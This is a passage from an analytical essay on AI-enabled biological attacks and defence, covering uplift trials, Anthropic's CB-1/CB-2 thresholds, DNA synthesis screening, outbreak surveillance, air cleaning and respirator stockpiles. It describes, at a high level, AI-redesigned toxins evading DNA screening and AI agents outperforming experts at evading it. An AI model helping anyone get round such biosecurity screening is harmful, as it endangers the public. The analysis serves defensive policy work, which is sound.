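Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also makes speed central to his argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Biology is the destructive use of AI that worries him most. He points out that a biological agent spreads by itself, while the defender has to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. Much of the damage is done before this response takes effect unless it is extremely fast, which he says is rare.

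He supports research into defences, including vaccines that developers can adapt quickly to an attack, and thinks future technology could conceivably give defenders the advantage. Until then, he expects prevention to be the main protection. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defence might keep up with AI-led attacks with enough investment.

Amodei also thinks AI could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. At present, somebody with the skill to release a plague probably has a good career and little reason to do it. Most people who want to kill at random lack that skill, but a capable AI could supply it. Amodei takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for a months-long project, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people, because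 only one of them has to succeed.

Anthropic sells AI models with the kind of safeguards that Amodei wants other companies to adopt, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His estimate of how many people might attempt an attack is hard to check, but the COVID-19 and Bundibugyo timelines support his claim about the speed of the response.

### Could AI shorten the whole response?

The case against relying on a stronger AI is weaker if AI can speed up more than vaccine design. The benchmark for a fast response is the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. Cutting the response from 326 days to 100 would mean making it about 3.3 times as fast. AI alone could do that only if it could speed up steps that take at least 69 per cent of the 326 days.

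The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission, thinks AI could significantly shorten development, but its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) says the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". According to the report, AI is already improving work such as the design of antigens (the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise), disease surveillance and the search for new uses of existing drugs. But a better model wouldn't directly remove most of the obstacles the report describes, such as poor access to samples, regulators with different rules, shrinking budgets, too little manufacturing capacity and people's reluctance to be vaccinated.

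The Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak tested the 100 Days Mission. Day 100 fell on 25 August, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), and three months later there was still no approved vaccine. The count began only at the emergency declaration, 12 days after the first alert. If infections doubled every five days, an outbreak would grow about fivefold in those 12 days.

AI might help more by making some steps unnecessary. For example, it might find that an approved drug works against the new disease. Doctors would already know the drug's side effects, and factories would already be making it. A more effective vaccine may also need a shorter trial, because a large difference between the trial groups shows up sooner. Catherine Smallwood, a WHO representative in the DRC, told the news agency AFP that the length of the Bundibugyo trial would depend on how effective the vaccine proved to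 be, allAfrica reported. She expected initial results in January 2027. AI could also help choose trial sites where infections are rising and check the results as they arrive.

This objection gives the strongest reason to think the attack's outcome depends on the defender's AI. If AI could affect 90 per cent of the response, a defender with an excellent model might contain an outbreak that would overwhelm one with a mediocre model. No response so far has come close to that share. Even then, a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would be too late for 105 million people if the disease spread as fast as in the example.

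### Slower spread gives the defender time

People can also slow a disease themselves. The size of the outbreak depends on how many times infections double before the response takes effect, so making each doubling take twice as long helps as much as halving the response time. The table shows the number of infections, again starting from 100.

| Time until the response takes effect | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 20 days |
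|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6,400 | 800 | about 280 |
| 60 days | 410,000 | 6,400 | 800 |
| 100 days | 105 million | 102,000 | 3,200 |

If people cut their contacts enough, the outbreak shrinks without a vaccine. Health workers stopped the first SARS epidemic in 2003, after about 8,000 known cases, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. This worked partly because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. Isolation works much less well against a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, as COVID-19 did. People also can't stay at home indefinitely, because somebody has to staff the hospitals and deliver food.

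Isolation requires very little AI, so it doesn't by itself make the result depend on who has the better model, but it gives a defender with good AI time to use it. Suppose that isolation slows the doubling time from five days to 20 and AI cuts the response from 100 days to 50. Then about 570 people catch the disease, compared with 3,200 with isolation alone and 102,000 with the faster response alone. Earlier detection would also help, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that computer-optimised wastewater monitoring may provide it, though uneven coverage and incomplete reference data limit such monitoring.

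### Agents that spread poorly

Many agents that an attacker might release would not cause a pandemic. If each infected person infects an average of $R$ others and $R$ is below 1, an initial group of $N$ infections leads to a total of:

$$\frac{N}{1-R}$$

With 100 initial infections, the total number of infections is 200 if $R$ is 0.5 and 1,000 if it is 0.9. That could still be a terrible attack, but the outbreak ends by itself, and the defender's AI has little to do with that. A pathogen that spreads poorly is less likely to cause a catastrophe, but releasing it is still not a relative-capability attack.

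A stronger defender can help more against a disease that spreads slowly but doesn't die out. Between 22 July and 30 November, confirmed Bundibugyo cases doubled roughly every two months. At that average rate, the DRC would have had about 4,200 cases on day 100, so around two thirds of the cases it had confirmed by the end of November came after that day. A proven vaccine on day 100 could have prevented many of them, if health workers had been able to reach the people at risk.

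Slow spread also reduces the number of doses the defender needs. The DRC trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the close contacts of each confirmed patient, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*. Gavi has bought 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine for use if it works, more than 120 for every confirmed case so far. With a fast airborne disease, health workers could not trace contacts quickly enough and would have to vaccinate whole populations.

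A stronger AI could prevent much of the harm from a slow-spreading disease if governments and health services use the time well. With a fast one, the physical work of responding may by itself take too long. For its scenario of a fast-spreading airborne pathogen, RAND analysed respirators and air decontamination, which can be used before a vaccine is developed. An attacker who wants a pandemic has good reason to look for an agent that spreads quickly, but may not be able to make or obtain one.

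## What a biological attacker needs before release, and how much of it AI supplies

Once a fast-spreading pathogen is released, better AI can do little to prevent the harm. A defender's best chance is before release, while the attacker still has to finish a long project that can fail at many points.

The threshold $T(K)$ applies to everything the attacker has, including people, equipment, materials and AI. A trained virologist with a mediocre chatbot may be much closer to it than a novice with the best model. A model's score on a biology test is therefore not enough to tell whether an attack has become possible.

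### What AI can and cannot supply

An attacker needs intent, knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and a way to deliver the agent.

The intent to attack still comes from people. Most people don't want to commit terrorism, says David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* There is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

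AI helps most with knowledge. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a language model can retrieve obscure facts about pathogens and connect ideas from different fields faster than any literature search.

Laboratory skill is harder for AI to supply because people learn much of it through practice and can't easily write it down. A model can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but somebody still has to carry it out. Automated laboratories might replace some of this manual work. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The protein's cost per gram fell from $698 to $422, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. Few attackers own such a laboratory, and a company that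 rents one out can check what its customers are making.

AI can also help an attacker plan purchases and think about delivery. But it can't make a supplier fill an order, and delivery requires its own equipment and testing.

If all $n$ steps of a project must succeed, and step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ independently of the others, the chance that the whole project succeeds is:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

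In Olvera's example, an attacker must complete seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent. If AI raised the chance of success to 90 per cent for three of the steps, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold, but only to 4.6 per cent, because the other four steps would be as hard as before. AI would have to raise all seven to 90 per cent to give the attacker a roughly even chance.

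This calculation can make an attack look harder than it is, because an attacker may be able to retry a failed step. Someone who gets three independent tries at each step, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, completes all seven steps about 39 per cent of the time. But retrying takes time, money and materials, and gives other people another chance to notice. The attacker also has to realise that a step failed, so AI that diagnoses mistakes could matter more than AI that only gives instructions.

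### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial measured uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm. Its tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience; 77 could use the internet and the leading language models, and 76 could use only the internet.

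Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures. The staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

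The trial had this problem because the work was much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

More people completed individual tasks, and AI seemed to help somewhat with these. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

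Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

A modest uplift could compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of seven independent steps, success at all seven would be almost twelve times as likely. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, however, since the uplift estimated with the same model for the three core tasks together was only 1.32.

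The nine people who finished the core tasks were still far from having a weapon. The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks into one project and delivering anything. But a real attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks or start with more skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In the trial, biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but few participants had much experience.

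### Why mid-2025 models limit the evidence

Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Anyone can now download open-weight models that score higher on general benchmarks. Whether a better model would have changed the result depends on why they failed.

If the participants failed because they lacked hands-on practice, a better model would help little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered more than reading about it. But an analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A more accurate model could remove that part of the barrier.

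Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, in a 2025 paper for RAND, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They say that written instructions can convey much of what an attacker needs, and that models from 2024 could already guide someone accurately through making a known virus. However, they assessed only the text of the guidance, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when people try to follow such guidance.

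Novices also don't make full use of the models they have. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. More practice or a better interface could therefore increase uplift without any improvement in the model.

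*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including several by AI developers. Most found no significant effect, but most were very small.

| Study | Participants | Type of study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team study, 2024 | 15 teams | AI and web against web alone | No significant uplift |
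| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Controlled trial with Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Digital tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | Work on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant uplift on the core tasks |

Another trial, combined with testing by experts, found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. The clearest gains are in work done at a computer, which is consistent with AI supplying knowledge more readily than laboratory skill. But an eight-person laboratory study would detect only a very large effect, so the null results are only weak evidence against moderate uplift.

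Trials with 2026 models are scarce, and there appears to be no public laboratory trial of one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether a pre-release version of a model called Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, covered a single pathogen and found no statistically significant difference. It doesn't support the report's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift, because comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search, and 20 people are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

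### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Without such a trial, the main public evidence about the newest models comes from their developers' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing novel weapons.

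Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it restricts to vetted users, has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It had called the CB-2 decision much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

CB-1 capabilities now extend beyond the most restricted models. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having them and, according to its page on Sonnet 5.5, released that model with the same protections on the same basis. Open-weight models have caught up quickly in other areas, so one with similar abilities and removable safeguards may follow soon.

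These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial, in which AI didn't help novices finish. Anthropic's models are about a year newer, and "significantly help" is a lower bar than completing the work. Anthropic's finding is a reason to take the threshold seriously, but the company applies CB-1 protections as a precaution, without evidence that a novice has built anything with a model's help.

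The CB-2 judgement is even harder for outsiders to assess. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations, and knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. The definition of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that it used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The definition now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks more demanding, so a model that falls short of CB-2 today might have come closer to meeting the old definition.

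### Biology models that need little compute

Withholding a developer's best model can delay attackers only if the attack needs a model that capable, and some biological design work may not. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that a relatively lightweight model can design toxins or novel viruses that infect bacteria if developers fine-tune it (train it further) on detailed genetic or structural data. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised genome models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

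The cost of training a model determines how much time a compute lead gives the defender. If the price of a fixed result falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, as it did for the image classifiers that Pilz and colleagues studied, an attacker with $10,000 would have to wait about nine years to train a model that costs $1 billion today, and less than two years to train one that costs $100,000. The attacker could train a $10,000 model immediately, which leaves the defender no time. Fine-tuning a published model costs even less, because someone else has paid for most of the training.

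More than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools have been released since 2019, according to a count cited in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Most people lack the expertise to run these tools, so Lee and colleagues, at RAND, tested whether agents built on seven leading language models could run them instead. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent at identifying a suitable tool for a given function, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate two tools for simple tasks, though most did so inconsistently.

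Closed models often refused to help, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. These refusals offer some protection as long as closed models are much better at running the tools, but an attacker would have good reason to switch to an open-weight model.

Evidence that low-compute models make an attack easier is still limited. The claim that lightweight models are enough is a journalist's generalisation, and a design is only a small part of a weapon. Someone who wants to reproduce a known pathogen may not need a design tool. Low-compute models matter more for novel agents, where rare expertise is the obstacle. For those agents, specialised training data may be easier to control than computing power.

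### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Before release, an attacker may have to get past people and systems that can stop the project. Getting past them often depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the defender's. The best-documented case is the screening of synthetic DNA, which researchers order online from companies that make it. A company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

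AI can weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles anything in the database. A Microsoft-led study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), found that existing screening software could not reliably detect such designs. Up to 100 per cent of the redesigned versions of one toxin escaped detection, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025).

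*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that, after a software fix, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the designs that computer tests had judged most likely to work. This average isn't directly comparable with the earlier worst-case figure, but the improvement was clearly large. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

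Microsoft says the team took ten months to develop the fix and send it to DNA companies around the world. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by less than that. The defenders made the redesigns with open-source software that attackers could also have used, so they had no lead in tools either. They had an advantage because they found the weakness first, worked quietly and could change every participating company's software at once. Better AI should help with the next weakness much as it helps find flaws in a browser.

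*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at a task that involved evading synthesis screening. Screeners will therefore continue to need regular tests as well as updates. In August 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, began supplying DNA companies with a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, 200 of them known to be dangerous and 200 known to be harmless.

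Even a 3 per cent miss rate is too high against an attacker who can keep trying. Screening is much stronger if a suspicious order also leads to an investigation, because then a single failed attempt can end the project.

### Suppliers who do not screen

Screening DNA orders doesn't stop an attacker who can buy from a company that doesn't screen, and in the United States screening has been largely voluntary. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays orders and sometimes means turning away business, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, which gives him a commercial interest in one. But mandatory screening also has support well outside the DNA industry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling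 for it, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the market. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders with software that NIST has verified and check who their customers are. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. Violations can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

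NTI thinks the policy leaves a serious gap because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, relays experts' comments on other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part.

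Congress could extend the rules to every supplier in the country, and bills in both chambers would do much of this. The United States has less direct power over foreign suppliers, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it internationally without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts.

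*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and helped to fund the laboratory trial. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened, and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, 72 per cent of suppliers would stop it. An attacker choosing a supplier blindly would probably alert someone, but one who knew which suppliers made up the other 28 per cent would face no effective screening.

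For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Such secrecy is fragile, however, and better software at the 72 per cent doesn't stop attackers from using the rest. A supplier that doesn't screen, like an unpatched computer, lets an attacker get around the defender's better AI.

### Noticing suspicious preparations

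An attacker may also reveal the project through unusual purchases, an unlicensed laboratory, requests for help or conversations with a chatbot. So far, the authorities have relied heavily on luck to notice these signs. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes unlicensed American laboratories that were discovered only by accident, and border agents who can seize suspicious material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

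AI could help investigators connect clues that look harmless separately. Suppose a project has six steps that other people might notice, investigators have an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising each one in time, and recognising any one is enough to stop the project. They then stop it about 74 per cent of the time. If better AI raises their chance to 40 per cent per step, they stop it about 95 per cent of the time.

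AI can reduce the number of clues an attacker leaves. Someone who can get advice from a model running on a private computer has less need to recruit a skilled accomplice or ask an expert, either of whom might go to the police. If only three visible steps remain, and investigators have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project at each, they will stop it about half the time. The defender's AI can't analyse evidence that the attacker never leaves, so a defender's lead in AI helps most where the attacker still has to deal with a supplier or another person.

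Watching for attack preparations means collecting information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Under the new American policy, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and verified screening systems must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A DNA order can reveal a company's unpublished research, and a chatbot conversation can reveal much more about a person.

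Suppose a system monitors a million customers, one of whom is planning an attack, and wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand. It will flag about 1,000 innocent people. If better AI cuts the error rate to one in ten thousand, the system will flag about 100. A more capable defender can therefore catch more attackers and protect privacy better, although the system still has to collect everyone's data to find the one attacker.

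Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, because people can obtain dangerous pathogens in other ways. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

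## Using a temporary lead to build lasting defences

A compute lead can still help against an absolute-capability attack if the defender uses it before attackers reach the threshold. A defender who learns what attackers will soon be able to do can use the time to improve the installed defences, for example by stockpiling masks.

The main reply to the claim that a lead is useless against such attacks is that the defender can use it to build lasting defences. This works only if the defender can finish them before the lead ends.

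### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments should use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, to make society harder to hurt.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at a given time, and a government can track it by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. That ability keeps getting cheaper after it first appears, so a government has to watch a growing number of people.

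She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner treats AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as fixed-capability problems, although for infrastructure this applies mainly to poorly run operators. She accepts that defenders can sometimes use a stronger model against attackers with a weaker one, but considers this only one part of adaptation. Much of the rest, such as training power company staff or storing protective equipment, needs no AI.

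A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by encouraging developers to keep new models private for a while. It can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defensive work begins before anyone has demonstrated them.

The buffer for AI help with biological threats has already been running for some time. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which Toner took as a sign that the buffer had opened. Anthropic has since begun to treat some of its models as able to give such help, and open-weight models usually reach similar capabilities within months. The new American policy on DNA screening takes full effect only in October 2027, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's warning, even though screening is one of the simpler measures because the software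 and suppliers already exist.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to work out which defences to build. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Governments can intervene in the first two steps by changing what developers build or who gets it. Adaptation means taking those two steps as given and intervening in the other three.

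Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The table adds a pathogen release for comparison.

| Intervention | Deceptive emails | Pathogen release |
|---|---|---|
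| Avoid | Hide the staff's names and contact details | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Train staff to recognise the emails, and let few people open sensitive files | Clean the air and hand out masks |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, to mislead whoever buys them | Treat the sick and keep food and power supplies running |

These interventions affect different parts of the earlier formula, $F(a, d, K)$. Avoidance mostly reduces the attacker's total capability, $a$, by withholding something other than AI. Defence improves $K$ and so raises the threshold. Remedy leaves the attacker's chance of success alone and reduces the harm, $H$, that a success causes. Expected harm is then:

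$$F(a, d, K) \times H$$

The expected harm from attacks depends on how many succeed and how much damage each one does, so halving either halves the harm. Backup generators that halve the harm a hospital suffers in a power cut may therefore help it as much as a security system that stops half of all attacks on the power grid.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. They warn that society can be slow to respond even to risks it understands well. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

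### Cleaning the air

Biological defences that work without anyone identifying the pathogen, such as filters, matter more if AI makes pathogens easier to alter. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI cannot yet invent a virus from scratch, so defence should centre on countering pandemics of known viruses. It also warns that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change viruses so that existing drugs fail. A filter would still catch an altered virus, even though the change could make a stockpiled drug useless.

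Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which damages the proteins and genetic material of airborne microbes. Older germicidal lamps use 254-nanometre light, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers usually direct it at the air near the ceiling. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most far-ultraviolet light, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on.

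In a 2022 experiment, British and American researchers continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and far-ultraviolet lamps cut the number in the air by 98 per cent within five minutes. A team at Columbia University later found that the lamps cut the amount of an airborne mouse virus by 99.8 per cent in a room where people were working.

Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents infections is less consistent, and most of it comes from the older lamps. During a 1941 measles outbreak in the Philadelphia area, about 13 per cent of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much smaller effects, perhaps because the children also met elsewhere. A recent randomised trial in Australian care homes found no significant reduction in infections on its main measure, although a secondary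 analysis suggested a modest one. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce some ozone, an irritant, so rooms that use them need adequate ventilation.

Ventilation removes infectious particles by replacing the air, and filters remove them by cleaning it. Engineers count both in air changes per hour, and can express the effect of ultraviolet light in the same unit. In a simple version of the Wells-Riley model, which epidemiologists use for airborne infection, the chance that a person in a shared room becomes infected is:

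$$P = 1 - e^{-k/v}$$

Here $v$ is the number of air changes per hour, and $k$ combines everything else, such as how infectious the other person is and how long the two people spend together. If the risk is 30 per cent with two air changes an hour, it falls to 11 per cent with six, 6 per cent with 12 and about 1 per cent with 60. The model assumes the air mixes evenly, so it understates the risk to someone sitting face to face with an infected person.

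A study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic found that the risk of infection was at least 74 per cent lower in those with mechanical ventilation. Only 316 classrooms had it, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result is roughly what the model would predict for a large increase in clean air.

How much this does to an outbreak depends on where people catch the disease. Suppose each infected person infects $R$ others, a share $c$ of infections happen in rooms with clean air, and clean air prevents a share $e$ of those. The new number is:

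$$R' = R(1 - ce)$$

If $R = 3$ and half of infections happen in places where cleaning the air would prevent 80 per cent of them, doing so lowers $R$ to 1.8. The outbreak still grows, but if each infection takes five days to cause the next, it doubles about every six days instead of every three. Masks that prevent half of the remaining infections would lower $R$ to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. Neither measure would be enough alone. Homes are particularly difficult because much infection happens there and governments rarely control their air.

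Guidance on indoor air has improved faster than the air in most buildings. In 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending at least five air changes an hour, and American ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling infectious particles. Both are largely voluntary. Companies sell far-ultraviolet lamps, but few buildings have them. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so contractors who equipped 10,000 a week would need more than 11 years to reach them all, though they could finish the most crowded ones much sooner.

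### Storing masks

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. Rubber ones last for years and take replaceable filters. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. In the example above, that would reduce a 30 per cent risk of infection to about 3.5 per cent.

That calculation assumes people wear their respirators correctly. In a trial covering about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, a campaign of free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about a tenth. The trial used loose-fitting surgical and cloth masks, and most people still did not wear them properly, so it is better evidence about such campaigns than about how well a good respirator protects its wearer. Respirators are therefore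 most dependable for people with training and a strong reason to wear them, such as nurses and the workers who run water and power plants.

Masks also have to be made before the outbreak. In early 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion respirators, and the national stockpile held about one per cent that many. Suppose a government wants reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers at $30 each. They would cost $1.5 billion, far less than a pandemic would cost, but factories making two million a month would need about two years to produce them. The government would also have to store them close to the workers, test how well they fit and replace old parts.

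### Noticing an outbreak early

Ordinary tests look for pathogens that scientists have already identified. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or swabs from air travellers. Software can then look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. An attacker could not hide an attack from this method just by choosing an agent for which no test exists.

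Catching an outbreak earlier takes more sequencing, because fewer fragments come from the pathogen. Suppose that when one per cent of a city has been infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the pathogen, and that analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident. They have to read a billion fragments. To raise the alarm when only 0.1 per cent of the city has been infected, they have to read ten billion. If infections double every five days, this tenfold increase in sequencing gives:

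$$5 \times \log_2 10 \approx 17 \text{ days}$$

AI could help to pick out the suspicious sequences, and cheaper sequencing would help more. But the warning protects people only if they can act on it, for example because the city already has masks to hand out. If a city of ten million takes ten days to hand them out, about 40,000 people would have caught the disease by the time everyone had a mask if it started at the earlier alarm, and about 400,000 if it started at the later one.

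During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in San Diego found new variants in wastewater up to two weeks before they appeared in samples from patients. The researchers already knew which virus to look for, which is easier than recognising a new one. The American wastewater network also tests mostly for known pathogens, but SecureBio, the non-profit that helped analyse the laboratory trial, sequences sewage from several American cities to look for unknown ones. Adding a sampling site may take only months, but building a network that covers many countries, with officials who have agreed how to respond to an alarm, would probably take years.

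### Weeks for software, years for buildings

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes Mythos as in some ways an easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used early access to repair their software, and a few weeks' lead may have been all they needed. Vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles take much longer. A few weeks were clearly not enough for the overloaded open-source maintainers, but even they only have to write and distribute code.

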